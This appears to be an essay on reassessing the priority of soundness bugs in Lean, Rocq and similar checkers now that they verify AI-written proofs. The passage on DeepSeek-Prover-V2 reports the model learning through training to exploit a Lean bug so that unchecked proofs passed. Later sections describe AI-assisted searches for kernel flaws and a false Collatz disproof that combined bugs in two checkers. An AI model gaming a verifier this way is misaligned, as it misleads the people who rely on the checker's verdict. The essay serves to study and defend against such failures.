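# Reassessing low-priority vulnerabilities when a tool becomes AI safety infrastructure

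## What these tools do and how they came to check AI

A proof assistant checks formal proofs that people or AI write in it. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. A solver automatically determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical constraints; engineers often use Z3 or cvc5. Mathematicians and engineers use these tools for work that is too long or intricate to check by eye, such as a proof of several hundred pages or the code inside a cryptographic library. A sandbox limits what a running program can read, change or contact.

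The people who built these tools designed them for expert users who wanted a right answer and had nothing to gain from a wrong one, and maintainers ranked bugs accordingly. In the past two years, and on a large scale in 2026, AI systems have begun to write the proofs and programs that go into these tools, and people accept or reject the AI's work based on the tools' output. An AI system that tries thousands of routes to an accepted proof may hit a flaw that an honest expert would hardly ever meet.

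### What each tool does

To prove in a proof assistant that the sum of two even numbers is always even, a user first writes the statement in a formal language: for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. The user then writes the proof. An even number is twice some whole number, so m = 2a and n = 2b. Hence m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number. The program checks that each step follows from the definitions or from earlier steps. The proof covers every pair of even numbers, whereas a test could try a million pairs and still miss a counterexample. Writing such proofs is tedious because, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, Lean requires every step, including those that a proof for human readers would skip.

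The program assures the user that a statement it accepts as proved follows from the axioms. A soundness bug is a flaw that breaks this assurance by letting the program accept a false statement as proved. The program does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject a proof of this statement, but it compiles the statement itself without an error. No repair to the checker would catch that mistake, so a person has to read the statement.

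A solver doesn't require its user to write a proof. Suppose a shop's program subtracts a voucher from a price. An engineer asks the solver for a price p between 0 and 100 and a voucher v between 0 and 50 such that p − v is below zero. The solver returns "satisfiable" with an example, such as p = 10 and v = 20, which anyone can confirm by running the program with those values. The engineer changes the program to refuse any voucher larger than the price, and the solver now returns "unsatisfiable", which the engineer reads as "no violation". A wrong "unsatisfiable" is the more dangerous error, because the user has no similar way to check it unless the solver also writes out a proof. Sometimes the solver gives no answer. Langley (2026) complains in *We have proof automation now* that it is easy to write something that keeps a solver running for hours, with no sign of whether it will ever finish.

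A sandbox might let a program read one folder and write to another, with no network connection. If the program then tries to delete the user's photographs, the operating system refuses. These limits apply to anything the program might do, but they fail if it escapes the sandbox. Sandboxes are relevant to mathematics because a Lean proof can contain metaprograms, code that runs while Lean builds the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, such code can perform arbitrary actions, and building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the whole machine, after which no further check can be trusted. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox before trying to compile them.

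### Why the kernel is small, and why one hole is enough

Users rarely write long proofs in elementary steps. Instead, they call tactics, which are metaprograms that search for the steps. Tactics can be large, sophisticated and full of mistakes, but this does little harm because the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks whatever they find and decides whether to accept it. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A kernel of a few thousand lines is short enough for one person to read in full and for someone else to rewrite in another language. For example, nanoda is an independent checker for Lean written in Rust.

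This arrangement concentrates the risk in the kernel. A bug in a tactic usually wastes an afternoon of the user's time, but a soundness bug in the kernel can, in principle, undermine every guarantee the kernel offers. Logicians have known since the Middle Ages that any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker accepts proofs of both P and its negation, not-P. From P, it follows that "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. Since not-P rules out P, Q must be true. Q could be the Riemann Hypothesis or the claim that a banking program never loses money, even if the bug is in an obscure feature unrelated to either.

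A soundness bug does not make existing theorems false. Most such bugs appear only in odd constructions that nobody would write in an honest proof, and a library that never uses those constructions is no less sound after the bug is discovered. Maintainers could therefore treat many of these bugs as serious in theory but unlikely to matter in practice, though that judgement depends on who is writing the proofs.

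### From expert's aid to judge of AI output

For most of their history, proof assistants were too laborious for general use. According to a retrospective cited by Langley, the engineers who proved the seL4 operating system kernel correct spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for each line of C. Solvers were one attempt to avoid that labour. According to slides from a Lean project talk, the solver Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but proofs about whole programs broke after a small edit. Leonardo de Moura, one of Z3's creators, started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic and hand-guided proof.

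Language models reduced the work of writing proofs. Langley explains that once the statement is right, a proof only has to exist, and its contents hardly matter. Nobody needs to understand the proof, like it or trust its author. This suits language models, which write quickly and can keep trying but are often wrong.

The first prominent success was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Many earlier attempts to make language models solve olympiad problems had failed, and *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) attributes the difference to symbolic representations and proof-checking frameworks, in AlphaProof's case Lean. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* compares Lean's role to the scaffolding of a game that an AI could play. The comparison is nearly literal, because AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning,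 a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and it was rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted. A false proof that gets past a flawed checker in a final check misleads the people who read the result, whereas one accepted during training earns a reward and makes the model more likely to produce others like it.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), published at the end of February, made the fullest case for building on this arrangement. De Moura argues that AI now writes code faster than people can review it, and that tests are not enough because a capable system can fit its code to any fixed set of them. He gives the example of an AI-written C compiler that hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. A proof covers every input, and the AI that writes it need not be trusted, because a small kernel checks every step. He attaches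 conditions: other people should reimplement the kernel in other languages, no single vendor should control the platform, and the verifier must be separate from the AI that produces the code, because it is "the last line of defense". AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle, ByteDance's SEED Prover, Axiom, Logical Intelligence's Aleph and Mistral AI were already building on Lean.

De Moura, who leads Lean's development, claims too much in his essay when he writes, "A proof cannot be gamed." This is true of a proof itself, but an accepted proof is only as good as the kernel that accepted it and the theorem statement it was checked against. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a soundness bug that came to light in Lean's kernel five months after the essay.

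The most visible tests came from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after about 88 hours. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, formalizing and verifying the result in Lean took another 17 hours. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a second team, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, published three related results with Lean proofs and held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

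In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, a little under half of them with Lean code. Buzzard advised on Xena asking some questions before believing any of it, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper and whether the code compiles. In around 38 cases the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the conjecture says no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant. Anthropic released a 70-page paper that names Claude as its only author, along with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) noted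 that no human mathematician had yet checked the proof. Less than four hours after Anthropic's release, OpenAI published its own proof with 440,000 lines of Lean. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Lean had verified every step of Anthropic's proof but could not establish whether the theorem in the file was the theorem in the paper.

The strongest case came three days before. On 20 November Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. There was a four-page note and no paper; the proof existed only as Lean code, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed. The code ran to 17 million lines, far too many to referee. Within about a day the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) declared full confidence in it. The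 Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out their grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was Mathlib's statement and not a lookalike.
- The official kernel and several other checkers, written in different languages, accepted the exported proof, which is inert data that cannot interfere with whatever reads it.

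This comes close to what de Moura had asked for, except that one of the checkers, con-leche, is largely Claude's work. The communities relied on con-leche because it carries a proof of its own consistency. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude implemented it and proved it consistent under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also used Claude Code to run many of the first checks. One company's models therefore contributed to the proof, to a checker and to running the checks. The verdict remains independent because of the other kernels and the dozens of people who compiled the code themselves.

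Companies publicize their work on software less, but that is where a wrong verdict would cost money. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline for cryptographic code that runs in production. One tool translates the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, engineers specify what it should do, people and AI provers write the proofs, and the kernel checks every proof the same way. In February 2026 Aleph proved two bounds on a function on which the soundness of a widely used cryptographic protocol depends. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is tiny, and people still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). Their conclusion that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" relies entirely on the kernel.

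Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*, is more guarded. His team at Axiom had an AI agent prove that two circuits compute the right hash functions. A missing constraint in such a circuit can let someone certify a false result. In June 2026, Zcash disclosed a gap of this sort that had gone unnoticed for four years and could have let an attacker mint unlimited counterfeit coins. Sun's team expected that the agent might reward hack, meaning get its work accepted without doing the task, so they added the Lean project's comparator, a tool for judging untrusted proofs.

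Comparator starts from a file in which a trusted person has written the theorem statement. It builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it replays the exported proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses only comparator to verify submitted solutions. In a thread that Hatfield (2026) began on the Lean chat server, Johan Commelin called it "the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs". According to comparator's instructions, reproduced on Lean's package index, Reservoir, its verdict can be trusted only if the sandbox has no bug that lets the proof escape and the Lean kernel is correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, the second condition becomes that at least one of nanoda and the Lean kernel is correct.

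### What is still a proposal

De Moura wants the foundations of modern software, from cryptography to compilers, rebuilt layer by layer with proofs included. In February he could show one experiment, in which Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression returns the original data. The proof covered only inputs below one gibibyte, a limit Claude chose for convenience. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark goes further, describing a process in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes having a solver approve each action before an AI agent takes it.

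These plans would rely on the tools more heavily than current practice does. In the documented cases, people use a checker to decide whether to believe a piece of mathematics or a claim about a program. Under Meijer's scheme, the checker's result would determine what an AI system may do, and a wrong result would take effect before anyone read it.

### The vocabulary of flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break a security guarantee. Triage means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, whether it is a security matter and how soon to fix it. Severity is an estimate of how much harm the flaw could do, and many organisations score it from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Priority is the flaw's place in the queue for repair, which depends on severity but also on how likely anyone is to run into the flaw.

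A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier and record for one vulnerability, so that everyone who uses the software can tell they are discussing the same flaw. A CNA (CVE Numbering Authority) is an organisation authorised to assign those identifiers and write the records. An embargo is an agreed period in which the finder and the maintainers keep a flaw private until a fix is ready.

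All of these depend on the threat model, a project's statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the project promises to protect. Lean's manual has a short threat model that defines a proof attempt as honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes, and as malicious if its author deliberately tries to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

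That is a precaution, and the evidence for it is mixed. De Moura wrote in October that AI agents are "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in Lean, including its kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) agrees that the models became very good at this during the year, but has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly told to.

Maintainers may have set aside a flaw years ago because only users trying to fool themselves would run into it. The faulty code may not have changed since, but a model now writes the input, perhaps millions of lines of it, and a cryptographic library or a celebrated theorem depends on the tool's answer. Does the old rating still hold, and who should reassess it?

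## How proof assistant projects rate flaws when users are assumed honest

Rocq's developers keep a public list of the critical bugs found in stable releases since version 8.0. Most entries have a line headed "risk", the closest the list comes to a priority. The copy of *critical-bugs.md* that accompanies version 8.20.0, from when Rocq was still called Coq, has 55 entries, and six of those bugs were still unfixed. Others have come to light since. Version 9.1, announced in September 2025 (Rocq, 2025), corrected a faulty check that had led to inconsistencies.

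### What the list records

The first field of each entry gives the component at fault. Twenty-two of the 55 bugs are in the code that computes with expressions while Rocq checks a proof. Others are in the typing rules, the module system or the axioms of a library. In three cases, the command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem left something out.

The next fields give the affected releases and the fix. Some bugs lasted a long time. A weakness in the rules that arrange types in a hierarchy, so that no type can contain itself, dates from May 2006. The developers fixed it in August 2019 and fixed a variant that November.

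A separate field covers coqchk, the standalone program that rechecks compiled proofs. Coqchk is unaffected in 27 entries, usually because it lacks the fast evaluator that contains the bug. It is affected in 11, including one bug found only in coqchk. The other 17 entries do not establish whether it is affected. Running coqchk is therefore certain to avoid only about half of the listed bugs, which is useful but well short of what a fully independent checker might offer.

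The list has no severity field. Such a field would hardly distinguish the entries, because most of these bugs let someone prove a falsehood, and therefore anything else. The ranking depends on the risk line, which the developers write in their own words. The 55 entries fall into the following groups by wording.

| Content of the risk line | Entries |
|---|---|
| Blank, missing or a question mark | 14 |
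| Unlikely to happen by chance or by mistake | 8 |
| Mentions chance, mistake or inadvertent use without calling the bug unlikely to be triggered that way | 7 |
| "None", "low" or "unlikely" for some other reason | 8 |
| "Moderate" or "medium" | 5 |
| Depends on whether the user relies on a particular feature | 7 |
| "Critical" or "systematic" outright | 2 |
| Only describes what the flaw needs or does | 4 |

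### What "unlikely to be activated by chance" measures

The developers who wrote "unlikely to be activated by chance" had in mind someone trying to prove a theorem they believed. The label is their guess at how often such a user's file would happen to contain the combination that triggers the flaw. It does not measure the harm a false proof would do, or how hard the flaw is to exploit for someone who knows about it.

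The developers rated the risk of an unfixed weakness in coqchk as "none (requires crafted .vo file)". A .vo file is a compiled proof. The rating is right for people who check files they compiled themselves, because they will never meet this flaw. It doesn't apply to people who accept compiled files from strangers, since a stranger could craft a file to deceive them. The developers rated only the risk of accidents because that was the risk their users faced. They knew that attacks were a separate matter, and in another label they predicted nothing worse than a crash "outside a deliberate attack".

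The ratings assume honest users, but they still give weight to accidental errors. One of the two outright warnings concerns an arithmetic bug that made a class of calculations wrong on 32-bit machines. The developer Enrico Tassi found another bug by running coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large library written in good faith. That bug's label includes the possibility that someone could exploit it by mistake.

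The Rocq project has also kept its ratings. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes one of the bugs in the command that lists assumptions. In August 2026, after Rocq bugs had begun to receive CVEs, the project still recorded this bug as unfixed, with a moderate risk for anyone who does not run coqchk.

### The case for rating bugs this way

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) consider how a bug in Rocq (formerly Coq) could affect CompCert, a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. They quote an estimate that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq. They also note that Rocq's list of these bugs rates them by whether someone could exploit them by accident. They consider this reasonable for CompCert because its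 designers were unlikely to try to prove false facts about their own compiler.

If users are honest, the bug can do harm only by accident. A developer would have to trigger it by mistake, the resulting code would have to look innocent to anyone who inspected it, and the faulty optimisation would have to apply so rarely that tests never exposed it. Monniaux and Boulmé call this "highly unlikely", which seems right for a compiler written by a known team, read by other experts and tested heavily.

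Experience with Isabelle supports the same conclusion. Lawrence Paulson, who created it, estimates that it has had about one soundness error a decade. In a mailing-list thread that Matthias Schmalz started, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. A maintainer with limited time would do more good by helping users state their theorems properly than by looking for obscure flaws in the kernel.

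The rates of one bug a decade for Isabelle and one a year for Rocq are not directly comparable, because Rocq's list covers library axioms and reporting commands as well as the kernel. Both rates also come from years when most users had no reason to search for such bugs, so they measure how often bugs surfaced and are a much weaker guide to how many existed.

Even a notorious bug could do little damage. Monniaux and Boulmé recall a bug in a fast evaluator that made falsehood provable in such a ludicrous way that it ended up on a satirical website. The risk line for that bug is blank in the list.

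Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, made the further argument that a reported flaw could hardly be worse than what Lean already allowed by design, which was for metaprograms to run arbitrary code. He was replying to Böving (2023), who in April 2023 had asked someone in charge to answer a vulnerability report on the project's issue tracker. The exchange took place in *Vulnerabilities*, a thread on the Lean developers' chat server. Ullrich added that the automatic tool behind the report had raised identical issues in 800 other projects. Eric Wieser thought it was still worth turning on a reporting feature, "even if we just ignore what's posted". Kevin Buzzard mentioned that he marked his students' Lean projects inside a virtual machine, and Johan Commelin suggested that a student might prefer to edit the spreadsheet with the marks.

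The jokes rest on sound reasoning. Anyone who built a stranger's Lean project had already let that stranger run arbitrary code on their machine, so a malicious author had no need of a subtle kernel bug. Fixing the bug would leave such an author with every other option, so the fix was not especially urgent for security. Lean's maintainers still reason like this. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), release notes from July, describes a soundness bug in the kernel as no new attack vector, because exploiting it requires a malicious metaprogram, which could already use more direct methods.

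The argument fails once the checker is isolated from the untrusted code. If a proof arrives as plain data and a checker on a clean machine reads it, the author can no longer delete files or alter Lean. The main attack left is to exploit a kernel bug that exported data can reach, so better isolation raises the priority of such bugs.

AI also removes the conditions that the CompCert argument relies on. Nobody can assume that a model shares the aims of CompCert's designers. No one will inspect 17 million lines of Lean for suspicious passages, and a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has no test suite that would expose a false proof.

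### A model that learned to use a bug

In spring 2025 Lean users found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had come to use a bug in Lean. Under certain conditions Lean dropped a theorem without an error, so the kernel never checked it and the faulty proof appeared to succeed. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) writes that people had thought this could happen only if someone put metaprogramming code before the theorem. The model triggered the bug with everyday tactics inside the proof.

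The model tried many things, some of them got past Lean, and training reinforced those. No one had asked it to look for bugs, and Rute does not suppose that it had a devious plan. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, the pseudonymous developer GasStationManager (2025) points out that DeepSeek's model and Kimina-Prover were trained like AlphaProof, with the checker's verdict as the reward. This works well if the checker is perfect, but if it has a flaw, enough exploration will find it.

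Suppose one attempt in a million hits a certain flaw by chance. A mathematician who submits ten thousand proofs over a career has about a 1% chance of ever hitting it, whereas a model that makes a hundred million attempts will hit it about a hundred times. On a hard problem, where a valid proof also turns up only once in a million attempts, about half of the accepted proofs will be bogus. If the statement is false, all of them will be. Training then rewards the bogus proofs along with the valid ones, so the rate at which the model hits the flaw does not stay at one in a million.

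Chris Bailey asked in Rute's thread whether the bug had made the model worse or had only inflated DeepSeek's results. GasStationManager answered that the model now sometimes produced invalid proofs and had probably learned to do the same in similar situations. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion measured it. Rute also noted that nobody had seen the model's reasoning, which may have treated the faulty step as legitimate.

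GasStationManager proposed planting false statements among the training problems as canaries, since an accepted proof of one would reveal a broken checker. But developers who discard each model caught this way may end up with models that avoid the canaries and exploit the same flaws elsewhere. Rute's concern was that a language model may not attempt a blatantly false statement.

Another idea was to have a second model read the proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both spotted the unfinished step in DeepSeek's faulty proof, but they also rejected another DeepSeek proof that had passed the proof checkers, because they could not follow its long chains of tactics. They did better on a few further proofs, but a model that rejects valid proofs can be used at most to warn of possible errors.

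This case involved one model and one bug outside the kernel. In December 2025, Rute wrote in Hatfield's thread that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks had been rare so far. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* casts some doubt on this. It opens by arguing that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers on purpose, or found some because a model was exploiting them for reward.

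### A deliberate search

In March 2026, experts guided Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in an open search for soundness bugs. It found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Seven is a large number for one experiment compared with the historical rate of one critical bug a year, even if some of the proofs rest on the same flaw. Even if the label "unlikely to be activated by chance" were correct for every one of those flaws, it would not have helped predict this result.

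The experiment shows what a model can do when experts direct it at a checker, but not how far it would have got alone or whether it would have started at all. The counts also don't rank the two programs, since a search that finds no flaws is weak evidence that none exist. In July, Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered the Lean kernel bug that the 4.32.1 release fixed. People also kept finding flaws in Rocq, including the one described in VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, which credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard.

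### Rute's proposal

Rute had drawn a practical conclusion from the DeepSeek case as early as May 2025. He wanted Lean to have one officially supported tool for judging proofs from untrusted authors. It would do three jobs:

- recheck the exported proof in a trusted kernel;
- trace every axiom the proof uses, without relying on Lean's ordinary command for listing them;
- compare the theorem with a reference version that someone else had written.

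Two volunteers had already built similar tools. Rob Lewis had built an autograder for students' work, and GasStationManager had built SafeVerify. Neither tool had official support, and Rute feared that both might rely on buggy components.

The comparison with a reference would have caught DeepSeek's faulty proof. Rute replied to people who said DeepSeek should have run lean4checker, an official program that rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, that this would not have been enough because lean4checker did not check that the theorem was present. A file missing the theorem has no errors to find. The comparison also catches files that change the meaning of familiar notation, so that Lean correctly proves something other than what the reader sees. Lean's official tools accept these files, even though no soundness bug is involved.

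Rute's triage rule was that if the tool ever accepted a proof that did not meet its conditions, everyone should treat the failure "like a kernel bug (even if it isn't technically in the kernel)", as something that shocks people and that the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, fixes quickly. Until then, a bug's priority had depended largely on where it was. Lean's users did not agree on whether the command that lists axioms was part of the trusted system or just a convenience. Rocq's developers had settled the equivalent question by putting failures of their own command on the critical list. Under Rute's rule, priority would depend on whether someone relying on the verdict had received a wrong one, regardless of where the bug was.

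Bailey doubted that one tool would suit everybody. Replaying a whole project takes time and computing power, which is acceptable for a famous theorem but far too slow for a training loop that checks proofs constantly. He expected AI companies to put their own needs first when these conflicted with a common standard. In GasStationManager's thread, Rute proposed a compromise: a fast checker for training and a rigorous one for every published result, with occasional rigorous runs during training to spot bugs in the fast one. This would protect readers of the results, but the weaker checker would still determine the reward, which is how DeepSeek's model picked up its habit. The rigorous runs would therefore have to be frequent enough to catch a bad habit early.

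### Lean's four levels of checking

The Lean project created the repository for comparator in June 2025, a month after Rute's post, and the tool follows much the same plan. The manual now lists it as the highest of four levels of checks.

How strictly a user should check a proof depends on whether the Lean Language Reference classes it as honest or malicious. An honest proof may use buggy tactics, but it may not contain code that clearly serves only to get round the system. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, so DeepSeek's faulty proof is malicious in this sense, whatever the model intended. This rule is sensible because a user can find out whether anyone has reviewed a proof but has no reliable way to find out what a model intended.

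| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem; guards against unfinished steps in it and honest bugs in tactics | Authors of imported libraries are honest, made the same check and used no unsound axioms |
| Printing the axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere the theorem depends on | Authors of imported libraries are honest |
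| lean4checker | Replays stored proofs through the kernel; catches bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's state, and metaprograms that bypass it | Those authors are not "very cunningly malicious", have not compromised the machine and have not changed how Lean reads the statement |
| comparator | Guards against a proof that attacks the machine or changes how Lean reads the statement | The trusted statement, the sandbox, comparator's own code, Lean's logic and its kernel |

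At every level the user still has to read the theorem statement as well.

The first two checks do little against a hostile author because they run inside the Lean process, which the author's code may have altered. lean4checker starts afresh but reads the stored files without validating their format, so an attacker can craft a malformed file. The manual recommends using lean4checker routinely to guard against bugs and deter simple attacks. Comparator closes these gaps by keeping the author's code in the sandbox and validating the exported proof's format before loading it.

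Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the user must also trust the whole compiler. lean4checker and comparator cannot check such proofs because neither has access to the compiler, so a user who wants the strictest check has to avoid this shortcut. When GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, a set of competition problems, all passed except eleven that used the shortcut. GasStationManager looked more closely at one of the eleven, which used it harmlessly to count a small set.

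The manual classed every unreviewed AI proof as malicious, which was hard to reconcile with its advice that comparator should be necessary only for "high risk scenarios". Its examples were proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions, neither of which covered a company that trained a prover or accepted a model's proof about the company's own software. When the developers wrote that page, comparator also used only Lean's official kernel, so a kernel bug would have defeated even the highest level of checking.

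Comparator was also very new. In October 2025, the instructions in leanprover's *Comparator* (2025) opened with a warning that nobody had independently tested its resistance to malicious input. In December, Rute described it as at best in beta. By July 2026, the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 called it the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs, without mentioning marketplaces or prizes. Under the manual's definitions, possibly dishonest proofs include all AI output that nobody has reviewed.

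The manual has no equivalent of Rute's rule for failures. It lists the sandbox and comparator's own supporting code among its remaining assumptions. A fault in either could let a false theorem pass, but the manual does not state how urgently anyone would fix one.

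## The Lean flaws of 2026 and what decided their priority

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within six days. Either one let a malicious metaprogram get any statement accepted as proved, so the bugs could not be ranked by their consequences. Comparator, which the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors, stopped attacks that used one of the bugs but not attacks that used the other. Since then the developers have sorted kernel flaws by whether Comparator stops attacks that use them.

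### A bug that comparator stopped

Patrick Hulin found the earlier bug with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1 on 22 July but did not consider it a new attack vector, because a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already had more direct methods of attack. They added in the release notes, part of the Lean Language Reference, that comparator was unaffected.

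The reassurance about blunter methods matters to people who build a stranger's proof without isolation, while comparator users depend entirely on comparator being unaffected. Both reassurances applied to Hulin's bug, but the developers still put out a release just to deliver the fix.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

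Kumar knew his proof was invalid. According to Max von Hippel, who works on formal methods and computer security, Kumar had found the bug and used the disproof as a cheeky advertisement for his new company. The company relies on Candle, a rival proof checker that Kumar helped write and that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it. De Moura writes in his postmortem that the developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

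The kernel skipped a check on one part of certain data-type definitions, so it could accept a malformed one. Triggering the flaw requires a metaprogram that passes the definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's front end catches the error in ordinary source. In that respect the flaw resembled Hulin's, and someone who considered only this might have given it the same reassuring label.

But the malformed definition stays in the proof when Lean exports it. Comparator confined the metaprogram to the sandbox, as it should, but then gave the exported definition to a clean kernel that lacked the same check. The argument about blunter methods no longer applied, because an attacker could exploit the bug even against comparator, as the developers acknowledged in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

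De Moura stresses that this was an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. The distinction makes no difference to someone who has accepted a false theorem, but it matters for the repair. Programmers can restore a missing check without affecting valid proofs, while a flaw in the logic might have required changes to the logic itself.

### Why the independent checker accepted it too

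Nanoda did check the part of the definition that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it fail to verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it where Lean's kernel didn't check, so both checkers accepted the proof.

Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof passed a version of nanoda about a week old, but an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. Kumar told the developers that he thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that the timing arose because models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available. If he is right, flaws in different checkers are likely to surface in the same few weeks, when an attacker has most to gain by combining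 them.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. That is a fair reading, but a second checker protects less against an attacker than against accidental errors. Suppose each of an honest user's proofs has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a bug in one checker, and the same chance of hitting an unrelated bug in another. A proof will hit both about once in a trillion times. An attacker instead looks for a bug in each program and then for a proof that uses both, so the second checker adds to the attacker's work without multiplying it a millionfold.

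An attacker cannot always combine two bugs. If a proof exploits a flaw in one checker, the other will usually reject it, and the two flaws may require incompatible things of the proof. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with another because it left a gap that the attacker could fill with whatever nanoda would wrongly accept. The developers made much the same point in the 4.32.2 notes and urged anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

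Running a separate program doesn't always provide an independent check, either. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same bug as the official one because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official kernel. Both kernels would have accepted a proof that exploited the bug. Carneiro is also proving that lean4lean implements Lean's theory correctly. That proof did not yet cover this kind of definition, and de Moura says trying to finish it would have exposed the bug.

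### How the developers sorted the next flaws

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. He found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught and the developers fixed. They also added checks that would make future mistakes harder to exploit.

Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included these changes and the July fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes and gives the effect on comparator users for each change that fixes a real or possible soundness bug.

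| Developers' classification | Changes | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug that affects comparator users | 2 | The Collatz bug; a failure to recognise that some types may be propositions |
| Soundness bug that does not affect comparator users | 3 | Hulin's bug; a flaw in the module system; a clash with names the kernel uses internally |
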